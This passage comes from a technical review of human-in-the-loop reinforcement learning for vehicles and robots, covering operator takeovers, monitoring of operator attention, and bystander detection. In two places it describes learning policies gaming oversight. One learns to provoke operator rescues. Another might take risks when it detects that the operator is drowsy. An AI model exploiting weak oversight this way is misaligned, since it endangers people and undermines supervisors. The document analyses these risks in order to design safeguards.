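The term on the right applies only during a takeover. Training shrinks it by lowering the value of the action the operator rejected and raising the value of the one she chose. If the policy accelerates towards a cyclist and she brakes, training lowers the value of accelerating in that state and raises the value of braking.

The squared term carries this information back to earlier states. It pulls *Q* towards the target

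$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')-\beta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is an action the policy might choose there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the target would also include the reward. Without a reward, what the policy learns about good driving has to come from the operator's choices. Slowing down ten metres before the cyclist leads to a state in which good actions are available, so it gains value even if she never took over at that point. The logarithm gives credit for keeping several actions likely, so that the policy keeps exploring wherever she allows it, and β sets the size of that credit.

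These two terms alone would teach the policy to misbehave. High values occur where the operator has been driving, so a policy can reach them by provoking her to take over. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C = 1-\frac{m\cdot h}{\lVert m\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and throttle, with braking as negative throttle. If the policy's action is full throttle, (0, 1), and the operator's is full braking, (0, −1), the cost is 2, the maximum. If the policy's action is instead braking with a slight turn, (0.2, −0.5), the cost is 0.07.

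This helps because people react late. By the time the operator takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would also apply to the correction. However, the formula compares only the directions of the two actions, so a policy that braked lightly when the operator braked hard would receive no penalty. The comparison of values above could still teach it the difference.

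A second value, *Q*ᵢₙₜ, adds up the intervention costs expected from now on. The policy then learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,m)-\beta\log\pi(m\mid s)-Q_{\text{int}}(s,m)\big]$$

In words, it should choose actions that the operator would approve of, keep trying alternatives, and avoid needing her help.

When Li and colleagues removed the intervention cost, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, where a person had always rescued it. With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, it learned not to move. Neither version completed a test drive, though the researchers trained each only once.

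### How much safer was the training?

The tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 50 generated road scenes with other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. One person sat at a steering wheel and took over by pressing a paddle. Training lasted about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%). The finished policy then drove alone through 50 new scenes.

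In the table, a violation is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. The two standard learners had no operator. One received penalties for collisions, and the other also had a limit on its average collision cost. The rates per 1,000 steps follow from the other figures.

| Driver | Violations in training | Training steps | Violations per 1,000 steps | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
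|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with penalties | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Learner with penalties and a limit | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

HACO had about a ninetieth as many violations in total as the learner with penalties, mostly because it needed much less training, while the other learner drove 33 times as many steps. Per step, the operator's presence cut violations by a factor of less than three. That figure probably understates how much she helped early on, when a beginner crashes most, because the other learner's average includes its later, more skilled driving.

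The last two columns are less encouraging, because HACO's policy collided about as often as the standard learners' policies and five times as often as the human expert. The operator had kept the training fairly safe, but the resulting policy could not safely drive alone. In another simulator, CARLA, the method's policy was not a finished product either, since it failed on about two drives in three. It matched a standard learner's success rate of 35% with 8,000 steps instead of 500,000, and its violations in testing were 11.84 against 80.84.

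The policy also picked up the operator's habits. People tend to slow a car down when they rescue it, so the policy learned to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions. When the operator took over rarely and then drove for a long stretch, the policy completed only 40% of its test drives, so it seems to learn more from short, frequent corrections.

### Considering the traffic behind

An operator concentrating on the road ahead may brake so hard to avoid a cone that the drivers behind her have to brake hard too. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for this in *HAIM-DRL*. They call their approach "human as AI mentor" and compare it to a driving school, where the instructor corrects the learner and the driver behind sounds the horn.

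The method keeps HACO's value, exploration term and takeover cost, and also subtracts a penalty for disturbing traffic. A standard car-following model predicts how the average speed of the vehicles behind will change if the car continues its current action for a short time. The penalty applies only when the car's acceleration crosses a set threshold, so gentle changes of speed are not penalized.

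Huang and colleagues ran both methods in MetaDrive with an operator who had seven years of driving experience. Violations in training were practically the same, at 29.8 with the new method and 30.1 with HACO. The operator drove for 7,759 steps instead of 8,369, and the policy completed 85% of its test drives instead of 83%. The rate of disturbances fell from 0.038 to about 0.023. (One table prints 0.0023, but the rest of the paper fits the higher figure.)

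The extra penalty made the traffic smoother but not measurably safer. That improvement may not carry over to real roads, because the simulated drivers behind the car followed the same model that the method used to calculate the penalty. The penalty also covers only vehicles, not people walking beside the lane.

### Learning from operators who make mistakes

HACO raises the value of whatever the operator does, so it assumes she drives well. Huang and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly and allowed their expert at most one failure. An ordinary yard worker at the end of a shift would probably not meet that standard.

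In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) weighted the operator's advice by how good it appeared to be. Their method keeps the usual reward and value estimates and adds a term that pulls the policy towards the operator's action. The pull grows with the estimated advantage of her action over the policy's, and the policy learns nothing from her action if it looks worse. The pull also weakens as training goes on, because a mature policy needs less help. An operator who braked unnecessarily would have little influence, provided the value estimates were right. But those estimates are least reliable early in training, when the operator intervenes most.

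The 40 participants used a driving simulator in which a car had to change lanes and overtake, sometimes with pedestrians crossing. They took over by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and control returned to the policy once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. This rule is convenient in a simulator, but if a driver held the wheel steady through a long bend, the policy could take over halfway round.

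Each run ended with a collision, so longer runs meant later crashes. Across training, runs averaged 93 steps with guidance from licensed drivers and 44 steps without it. After training, the policies trained with guidance completed every drive in five unseen scenarios, while those trained without it completed 84.6%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much people needed to watch. In one condition, ten people watched throughout and drove for 25.0% of the steps. In the other, the same people could help in only 30 of every 100 runs, with their screens off the rest of the time, and drove for 14.9% of the steps. The policies earned similar rewards, and the participants found the second arrangement less tiring. It works well for teaching but poorly for safety, because nobody could have prevented a crash in 70 of every 100 runs.

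The researchers concluded that their method makes no particular demands on the operator's skill, but the evidence for this is thin. Policies guided by ten practised drivers earned a higher average reward (−0.21) than those guided by ten people without practice, half of whom had no driving licence (−0.48). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real effect.

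In a further experiment, 15 people spent ten runs improving policies that could already drive. The policies then drove another 20 runs alone. While people were helping, three training methods earned almost equal rewards, between 1.02 and 1.06, so these runs did not show how differently the policies would perform alone. Afterwards, the method designed by Wu and colleagues earned 0.92 on average, while the simplest method earned 0.19, with large differences between participants. The simplest method had used the operators' actions to update its value estimates, but had not trained the policy to follow them.

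### Letting the machine ask for help

An operator who has to watch everything gets tired, and her judgement suffers. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan assigned the monitoring to a second piece of software, a gating agent, which decides when to call the operator so that she can look away in between.

Earlier systems used simpler rules for when to call the operator. Some called whenever the policy was uncertain, but uncertainty falls after a vehicle has been to a dangerous place a few times, even though the danger may not. Others imitated the operator's past interventions and so copied her excessive caution along with her good judgement.

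In the new method, AGSA, the gating agent estimates the long-run value of leaving the policy in control and of calling the operator, then chooses the option with the higher value. When called, the operator drives for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the call was justified and whether she drove better than during her previous turn. Her answers train the gating agent. The policy receives a reward of −1 for its last action before each call and 0 for every other action. The policy never imitates her driving, which limits the harm if she drives clumsily.

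For the human tests, Xue and colleagues recruited students who hardly knew the MetaDrive simulator. They added random delays and bursts of speed to imitate the difficulties of remote control. Participants rated their anxiety out of 5. The comparison below includes two methods, PVP and RLIF, in which a person watches all the time. Leaving the road also counts as a violation here.

| | PVP | RLIF | AGSA |
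|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needing a person, of 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| Violations in training | 64 | 63 | 51 |
| Test drives completed | 17% | 19% | 40% |
| Violations per test drive | 6.05 | 3.90 | 5.78 |
| Anxiety | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Training became safer when people watched less, probably because these people had little experience and delayed controls, and so were not very good at watching. An attentive expert with a responsive wheel might well have done better than the gating agent. AGSA's finished policy was no safer per drive than RLIF's, though it completed twice as many drives and so probably travelled further.

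A more serious difficulty is that the gating agent must itself learn by trial and error. Saunders and colleagues required any such system to block every new kind of catastrophe or make sure that a person is watching. AGSA did not come close to meeting this condition, with 51 violations in 20,000 steps. The gating agent also gets one-sided feedback. The operator says whether a call was justified, but she does not have to watch while the policy is driving, so she may never learn that the agent should have called her. When a call does come, she has to work out what is happening before she can help.

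### Learning on a real robot

All of these drivers were in simulators. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to plug in industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The arm can break a connector by pressing too hard, and it presses many times as it learns by trial and error.

The researchers first reduced how much the policy had to learn. Engineers usually know most of the steps in an assembly task, so ordinary programs handled the approach, the rough alignment and the return to the start. The policy learned only the final insertion, where it controlled three directions of movement instead of six.

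An operator began by demonstrating the task with a hand controller. During training, she could take over at any time by holding down a button, and the policy learned from equal shares of her demonstrations and its own recent experience. Operators intervened often at first and less as the policy improved. As in the driving tests, short, specific corrections worked best. Operators could also cause rare failures on purpose so that the policy learned to recover from them. This is a practical answer to the labour problem because nobody has to wait years for dangerous examples to occur. In the yard, staff could do something similar by pushing a dummy into the vehicle's path.

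The arm also had a force limit that did not depend on anyone's attention. A fixed limit would have been awkward, since a low one makes the arm sluggish in free space and a high one lets it crush the connector. Stranghöner and colleagues made the limit shrink as soon as the arm's sensor measured contact:

$$F_{\text{limit}} = F_{\max}\Big[c+(1-c)\,e^{-F/\theta}\Big]$$

*F* is the measured force and *F*ₘₐₓ is the limit in free space, here 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three kilograms. The constant *c* sets the lowest fraction the limit can fall to, and θ sets how quickly it falls. The researchers chose the constants so the limit settles at 5 newtons during contact.

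Suppose that *c* is 0.15, which makes θ about 1.27 newtons, and that the policy always pushes as hard as it may against something rigid. The limit starts at 30 newtons. Once the sensor measures 30, the limit drops to 4.5. It then rises to 5.2, falls to 4.9, and converges on 5. With badly chosen constants, the limit would keep swinging up and down, so the researchers derived a condition that rules this out.

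The limit reacts to measured force, so in this idealized example the first moment of contact can still involve the full 30 newtons. If the limit is updated at every pass of the control loop, which runs 500 times a second, that moment lasts about two thousandths of a second. The calculation assumes that the measured force equals the commanded force, so it ignores the momentum of a moving arm. The limit suits a connector that the arm approaches slowly, but the calculation is little use for predicting what happens when an arm swings into somebody's head.

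The robot learned to insert the connectors reliably within three hours of practice and became faster than a skilled person operating it by hand. The method also outperformed an earlier one that used human corrections without the programmed steps, and the robot coped with connector types it had not trained on. The main comparison used only two training runs per method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

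### Harm that the operator does not foresee

An operator can prevent only the harm she foresees in time, however good the learning method. Suppose a visitor steps out from behind a trailer in front of the yard vehicle. At 15 km/h, the vehicle travels four metres during the operator's one-second delay. If it then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs another three metres to stop, so she cannot stop it in time for anyone who steps out less than seven metres ahead.

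The mistake in that case was the vehicle's speed as it approached the trailer, and she would have had to correct it while the road still looked empty. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. They pointed out that only some driving catastrophes are of this kind, and they expected their scheme to work better for those.

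Huang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the probability of failure during training. The limit depends on how likely the expert is to fail to take over when the policy's action is unsafe, and how likely she is to do something unsafe herself after taking over. The derivation assumes that both probabilities are small. If she missed one dangerous action in a hundred and the policy attempted a thousand of them, she would fail to stop about ten.

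Dangers that the operator misses also affect what the machine learns. These methods treat an action the operator allows as acceptable, or at least give the policy no reason to avoid it. If the vehicle passes within a hand's breadth of a cleaner the cameras do not show, the operator does nothing, and the software records the manoeuvre as allowed. A blocker trained on her decisions would let the vehicle do it again.

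## Why must the machine watch its operator, and how can it?

If the yard vehicle's operator leaves the controls alone, software that learns from interventions would count that as approval, even if she had fallen asleep. She is also the last protection against the policy's mistakes, so the vehicle must estimate whether she can step in. *Operator monitoring* means estimating her attention, alertness or intention from her gaze, control inputs or physiological signals such as brain activity.

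### How supervision fails

Watching a machine that works well is difficult because so little happens. People gradually lose attention during a long, uneventful watch, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. If a finished policy makes only one mistake a month, the yard operator may not be paying attention when it happens. For example, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its operator was looking away from the road.

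Reliance affects even operators who are wide awake. If the vehicle makes one dangerous mistake in 2,000 trips, an operator who answers e-mails during every trip will see no harm from it on 1,999 of them, and each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer. A policy that makes fewer mistakes can therefore lead to more collisions. Suppose the old policy made 100 dangerous mistakes a year and the operator missed 10% of them, which gives ten collisions. If a new policy makes only 50 mistakes but she now misses 30%, there will be 15.

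Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024) found signs of reliance in a simulated control room. Their 47 participants, mostly students with little knowledge of chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. About half had software that named the likely cause of a fault and proposed a remedy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning suggested the exact setting for a control, and the participant decided whether to use it.

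With the software, participants reacted and recovered faster, faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower for *situation awareness*, which is how well a person notices, understands and anticipates what matters around them. When a second fault set off a flood of alarms, they found it hard to bring the plant back to normal and to follow the suggestions precisely.

The paper's abstract reports better situation awareness with the software, but its results and discussion report the opposite. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which group performed better overall. Among participants who had the software, those who followed its suggestions most closely had better situation awareness than the rest but a higher workload, so the software does not simply stop people thinking.

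### How long it takes to regain control

An operator who has not been following the task has to look at the scene, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Moving a hand or foot to the controls takes less time than the rest. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 41 drivers, aged 20 to 35, taking over control in a real car cockpit facing a curved screen.

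The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h until roadworks blocked its lane. A warning sounded 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car would reach them. Before the warning, participants had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a game on a phone or reading a book. Pressing the brake switched the automation off and gave the driver control of the steering and pedals all at once. The driver then had to slow down and move into the lane to the right, where traffic was travelling at about 80 km/h.

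Each person did this 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers. About 350 of them, or 27%, ended in a collision. (This estimate is based on the researchers' statement that a sample of 200 collisions was about 57.3% of the total.) The drivers were rested, had practised for 15 minutes and faced a takeover every two or three minutes, so they had far less time to lose concentration than someone on a long journey. On the other hand, the traffic was fairly dense, and nobody could get hurt.

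The time until a driver touches the controls is a poor measure of safety, as one collision shows. The driver had eight seconds' warning and pressed the brake after about one, which would have counted as a good takeover by reaction time alone. But the driver then carried straight on for a while, changed lanes and hit a car coming up from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over.

Longer warnings help, though drivers use up part of the extra time. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which each additional second of warning lengthened the takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. By that estimate, a driver with ten seconds' warning instead of four would take over 1.2 to 1.8 seconds later but still have over four more seconds for the manoeuvre.

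Evidence from real roads is less detailed. According to Sun and colleagues, public incident reports list thousands of crashes in recent years involving cars with partial automation, which steer and control their own speed while the driver remains responsible. Keeping the driver responsible therefore does not prevent every crash. The total alone is not enough to calculate a crash rate, which also requires the distance driven, or to tell how many of the drivers had stopped paying attention.

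### Stopping machines that only look unsafe

Operators also make the opposite error and stop machines that are in no danger. In the yard, a supervisor who cannot tell what a vehicle's sensors have detected may press the stop button when the vehicle is about to turn away from a parked trailer. Each needless stop takes her attention from the other vehicles.

In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assumed that supervisors have a mental picture of how well a robot can steer. A supervisor who underestimates the robot's agility will intervene while it still has plenty of room to turn. The researchers estimated the point at which each person would intervene, then made the robots turn away before reaching it.

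They calculated the same kind of safety value as in the racing filter, based on the smallest margin ahead, for a series of imaginary robots, some agile and some clumsy. Suppose a person intervened when the robot was at points *x*₁ to *x*ₚ. For imaginary robot *i*, with safety value *V*ᵢ, the mean and spread of the values at those points are

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}V_i(x_j),\qquad \hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big(V_i(x_j)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2$$

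An operator with a steady sense of danger should intervene at roughly the same value every time. The software therefore picks the imaginary robot for which the values at her interventions vary least, which is also the most likely explanation if her errors follow a normal distribution. It takes the mean of those values as her boundary.

In a simple case, the safety value is distance. A supervisor stops the yard vehicle at 6, 7 and 8 metres from a trailer, although it needs only 4 metres to turn away. Her boundary is 7 metres, with a spread of about 0.8. If the vehicle turned at 7 metres, she would still stop it about half the time, because her judgement varies. A designer could add twice the spread to her boundary and have the vehicle turn at 8.6 metres. This also makes the supervisor's job clearer, since a vehicle that comes any closer has probably not detected the trailer and needs her help.

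In the experiment, twelve people first steered a simulated robot for a minute, then showed where they would intervene as it drove towards obstacles. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. A robot failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and the supervisor could save it by removing the obstacle, which lost half as many points as a crash. The robots turned away at the true safety boundary, at the boundary learned from that supervisor, or at a conservative one that treated every obstacle as twice its size.

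| Boundary | Needless interventions per trial | Predicted, relative to true boundary | Observed, relative to true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

The learned boundary significantly reduced needless interventions compared with the true one (*p* = 0.0328), and the model had predicted the size of the reduction quite well from the earlier trials. But the conservative boundary, which used no knowledge of the supervisor, did at least as well as the learned one, and the difference between them was not significant. The learned boundary gave shorter detours for 9 of the 11 participants in that comparison, yet people did not prefer it, and their trust did not rise significantly. In a yard with plenty of space, staying well away from every obstacle may be enough.

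### What gaze reveals

A camera facing the operator can detect whether her eyes are open and which screen they are pointing at. It can also measure how she searches. Among other things, Sun and colleagues divided the driver's view into nine regions and calculated how evenly the gaze was spread over them:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log_2 9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of gaze readings in region *i*. The result is 0 if the driver stares at one region, 1 if the gaze is spread evenly over all nine, and 0.32 if it is split equally between two. Very low values can suggest tunnel vision, and very high ones a disorganized search.

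The simplest use of gaze is a rule outside the policy, such as slowing the yard vehicle once the operator has looked away from its camera view for three seconds. Such a rule catches an operator who is reading her phone but misses one who is looking at the screen and thinking about something else. Sun and colleagues cite research that found eyes on the road and hands on the wheel to be only weakly related to a safe takeover. Abbas and colleagues note that longer looks can reflect deep thought, interest or confusion. Gaze is more informative if the software also has the locations of the hazards.

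### Estimating a driver's limits from the driving

Control inputs are another source of evidence, and most machines already record them. Sun and colleagues used them to predict, in the first seconds after a takeover, whether it would end in a collision. Their reinforcement learning policy simulates a driver with human limitations instead of driving the car.

Four numbers describe these limitations: how badly the driver judges short distances, how badly the driver judges long ones, how strongly the driver reacts to objects that are approaching fast, and how long an action takes to follow a decision. The error in judging a distance *r* has the standard deviation

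$$\sigma(r)=\min\Big(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+(kr)^2},\;\sigma_{\max}\Big)$$

where σ₀ is the error at close range, σₘₐₓ is the largest error, and *k* is set so that the error reaches σₘₐₓ at 150 metres. With σ₀ at 0.5 metres and σₘₐₓ at 5 metres, the simulated driver typically misjudges the distance to a car 30 metres away by about 1.1 metres. The delay can be as long as two seconds.

The policy first trained for 50 million steps without limitations, which produced a nearly ideal driver. It then trained for another 50 million steps with limitations that changed at random every half second. The four numbers were part of its input, so it learned how people with different limitations drive, such as poor distance judgement or slow reactions.

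When a real person takes over, the software starts with 20 guesses at that person's four numbers. For each guess, it simulates the last half second and compares the result with what the car did. It gives more weight to guesses that match, and shifts all of them slightly so that the estimate can change as the driver recovers. It then simulates the next three seconds using the weighted average, and warns if the simulated driver crashes.

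The researchers tested this on 200 of the takeovers that had ended in collisions. They compared it with the nearly ideal simulated driver and a simple rule that all cars keep their speed and direction. The table shows how many collisions each method predicted at least the stated time in advance.

| Method | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with estimated limitations | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
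| Nearly ideal driver | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

Modelling the driver's limitations made a large difference, but half a second is too short for most people to react to a warning. It would be more useful to automatic brakes, which could cut the car's speed by about 14 km/h in that time if they braked at 8 m/s². The 58.5% figure is more relevant to a warning aimed at the driver.

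The test also doesn't measure false alarms. All 200 takeovers ended in a collision, so software that always gave a warning would have scored 100%. The software predicts collisions within the next three seconds, but the researchers counted a first warning as a success if it came at least half a second before the impact, however early it was. A mistaken early warning could therefore count as a success.

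Sun and colleagues used eye movements to check whether their four numbers reflected something real in the driver. When the estimated errors in judging distance were unusually high, the driver's eye movements were usually abnormal too, with an average match of more than 75%. For reactions to approaching objects, the average was 66%. However, any overlap in time counted as a match, and the broad definition of abnormal included the lowest 10% and highest 25% of readings on each of two gaze measures. Some matches would therefore have occurred by chance, and the researchers do not say how many. About half of the periods with abnormal gaze did not overlap with unusually high estimated distance errors.

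A more basic limitation is that the method has nothing to analyse before the takeover, because the driver isn't steering or braking. This is an argument for shared control over pure supervision. An operator whose hand is always on the lever constantly provides evidence about her reactions, whereas a supervisor might not touch anything for an hour.

### Predicting failure from control-room records

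Control rooms also record actions such as opening a procedure or switching a valve to manual. Abbas and colleagues combined these records with the plant's temperatures, pressures and alarms in a *hidden Markov model*. In such a model, the situation is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state makes some readings more likely than others and has its own probabilities of changing into the other states.

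One of the three states in their model corresponded to participants who went on to fail. During the flood of alarms, the model identified that state with 95.8% accuracy, often well before the failure. However, its inputs included data about both the operator and the plant. A rising reactor temperature may predict failure whoever is operating the plant, so the accuracy does not show how much the model had learned about the operator.

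Abbas and colleagues propose using the prediction to choose how much help to give. The system might offer a suggestion, check the operator's action against expert practice, or ask permission to carry out the recovery itself. They did not test any of these responses on people during the task. Asking permission has a weakness, because it requires a decision from someone the software has predicted will fail.

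### What brain signals add

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Coordinating human-robot collaboration by EEG-based human intention prediction and vigilance control*, Lyu, Maýe and colleagues (2022) used EEG to coordinate 17 people with a robot arm at the same table. The person and the robot each had to touch five blocks without getting in the other's way. An ordinary optimization program planned the robot's movements without reinforcement learning.

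A projector cast a flickering white disc onto the table, at 15 flickers a second. The brain's response to the flicker depends on where the disc lies in the person's field of view. The software could use the pattern of this response across the scalp to work out which block the person was looking at, and send the robot to another one before the person's arm moved. Its median accuracy in the first session after training was 88%, compared with 20% for guessing, but accuracy was as low as 50% for some people. To provide enough data, people had to look at a marked block for two seconds before reaching for it, and few workers would normally pause that long.

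The researchers also used the strength of the response, compared with background noise, as a measure of vigilance. They scaled it to a number *a* between −1 and 1, which set the limit on the speed of the robot's joints:

$$v_{\text{limit}}=(1+0.3\,a)\,V_{\max}$$

The robot could therefore move at between 0.7 and 1.3 times *V*ₘₐₓ. With this adjustment it touched 110% as many blocks as in a session where the person stood still, compared with 95% when it used only the prediction of the person's target and 93% when it could only track the person's arm. But the researchers fixed the limit in both comparisons at 0.7 *V*ₘₐₓ, the lowest value the adjustment allowed. Even a vigilance signal of pure noise averaging zero would have raised the average speed limit by 43%. A fair test would compare the adjustment with a constant limit of the same average.

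The safety results are more encouraging. Predicting the target kept the robot significantly further from the person's arm than tracking alone did, and the higher speeds did not significantly reduce that distance. The distance still fell below the intended 20 centimetres at times, mostly because people moved faster than the robot could retreat.

The signal may also not measure vigilance at all. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that some studies found the response weakens with fatigue, while others found it strengthens as attention falls. If the latter are right, the paper's formula would speed the robot up as the person stopped paying attention.

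*Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a brain signal directly in reinforcement learning. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. Ten people aged 18 to 29, none with driving experience, watched a simulated car as the car ahead braked suddenly, another car cut in, or a pedestrian crossed the road. They first pressed a button whenever they felt at risk, which gave the software examples to learn from.

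During training, the car's acceleration was

$$u=(1-k)\,m+k\,d$$

where *m* is the learning policy's choice and *d* comes from a standard formula for following the car in front at a safe distance. If the software classified the brain signal as "risky", *k* was 1 and the formula took over. Otherwise *k* was 0. This is switching, with a passenger's sense of danger as the trigger. The policy also learned to imitate the formula in those moments, much as other policies learn from an operator's takeovers.

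The researchers report that the policy learned faster and drove more safely and comfortably than one trained without this help. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the brain signal and how much from a competent driving formula. Switching to the formula whenever the gap became too short might have worked just as well, without anyone having to wear a sensor.

The fNIRS signal is also slow. Blood oxygen changes some time after the brain activity that causes it, and the software classified four seconds of data at a time. At 40 km/h, a car covers 44 metres in four seconds. The researchers therefore aimed to discourage reckless actions during training rather than to detect an intention to brake. EEG is much faster. One study they cite used it to recognize a driver's intention to brake 420 milliseconds after an emergency began, with 94% accuracy.

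These participants were passengers rather than operators, with no task and no controls, and the car responded to their feelings whether or not they wanted it to. A passenger may be frightened by a safe manoeuvre, like the supervisors who stopped robots that were in no danger. A passenger may also stay calm because the danger is out of sight. And a passenger's brain signals don't show whether the person responsible for the car is ready to take over.

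### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose the company installs a camera that checks the yard operator for drowsiness once a minute. She is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 minutes. It catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others.

| | Drowsy | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector gives an alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Detector stays silent | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

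Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or 27%. Drowsiness is rare, so a small percentage of the many good minutes outnumbers a large percentage of the few bad ones. In general, if *b* is the share of time she is drowsy, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The operator would get about four alerts an hour, three of them false. Before long she would probably ignore them or tape over the camera.

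Catching every drowsy minute would raise the share of alerts that are right only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%. The detector could also wait for two positive readings in a row before alerting. This works well if false alarms are independent from one reading to the next, but low sunlight that makes the operator squint for one minute may do so for the next ten.

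The example also shows that accuracy alone means little. This detector is right in 949 of 1,000 minutes, or 94.9% of the time, close to the 95.8% accuracy from the control room. A detector that never gave an alert would be right 98% of the time. To judge a monitor, a buyer needs to know its detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and how common the problem is where the machine will work. In the driving simulator, more than a quarter of takeovers ended in a collision, so even a crude warning would often have been right. On a real road, where collisions are far rarer, the same software could give mostly false alarms.

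### Acting on an uncertain estimate

An alert that is right 27% of the time can still be useful if responding takes little time or effort. A warning sound is cheap to install, but each false one makes the next easier to ignore and gives a tired operator another thing to handle. Highlighting is gentler. The display could draw a box around the pedestrian nearest the vehicle and hide everything that doesn't matter at that moment, but this helps only an operator who is looking at the display.

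Slowing down helps even if the operator isn't alert. At 15 km/h, an alert operator with a one-second delay can stop the vehicle in about seven metres. If drowsiness lengthens her delay to three seconds, she needs more than 15 metres. At about 7.6 km/h, she could stop within seven metres even with that delay. If the vehicle halves its speed for one minute after every alert, it loses about 34 minutes of driving in 1,000 to the 67 alerts, and nobody has to decide which alerts were real. On a motorway, though, a car that suddenly halves its speed endangers the traffic behind it.

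The machine can also keep control for longer. For drivers who react slowly, Sun and colleagues suggest briefly extending automatic driving, limiting the accelerator and preparing the brakes for a quick stop. For drivers who judge distances poorly, they suggest simpler displays, larger safety margins and stricter confirmation before a lane change. These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them. The machine also can't always keep control, because it often requests a takeover precisely when it cannot handle the situation. The yard vehicle can then stop and wait, as long as it isn't blocking an exit, but a car in the fast lane needs a plan for reaching a safe place without its driver's help.

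With a learning machine, giving the estimate to the policy as an input could be dangerous. The method of Li and colleagues, for example, penalizes the policy for each takeover. A drowsy operator takes over less often, so risky driving brings fewer penalties while she is drowsy. If the policy can detect her drowsiness, it may learn to take its risks at those times. It is safer to use the estimate outside the policy, for example to lower the speed limit that a safety filter enforces.

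The estimate can also improve the training data. If the monitor detects probable inattention for ten minutes, the software can leave those minutes out when it learns which actions the operator accepts. False alarms do little harm here, since they only remove some good data. With the detector above, the software would discard 67 of every 1,000 minutes, and the share of drowsy minutes in the remaining data would fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

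## How can the machine protect bystanders?

An alert operator can still approve of driving that puts other people at risk. Suppose the yard vehicle learns to pass half a metre behind pedestrians at full speed instead of waiting for them. Deliveries get faster, nobody gets hurt, and the operator sees no reason to brake. A cleaner who jumps out of the way every morning has no controls, so her objection never reaches the software.

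A reward for the operator's task can also leave out bystanders. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) repeat a warning from earlier research that an objective covering one aspect of the world can amount to indifference about the rest. They cite Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands in its way.

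Even an operator who notices the danger in time protects a bystander only if she cares as much about the bystander's safety and comfort as about her own task. For example, a wheelchair user who is late for an appointment may be happy to squeeze through a group of people even if this alarms them.

The machine therefore has to protect bystanders itself by detecting them, predicting where they will go, and limiting its movement accordingly.

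### Detecting people

Many person detectors are trained on recordings made by cars, but sensors on industrial machines often record people from other angles. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, on a crane 2.94 metres above the floor. They took five detectors trained on driving data, trained them further on only 29 hand-labelled scans of three people, and tested them on 76 scans of ten other people.

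The best detectors reached an average precision of 0.97 for people within one metre of the sensor, measured along the floor, and 0.84 for people within five metres. The second figure includes the easy cases close to the sensor, so the detectors probably did worse than that on people four or five metres away. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the person's true box by at least 10% of their combined area, so with boxes 80 centimetres long, a detection could be 65 centimetres off and still count.

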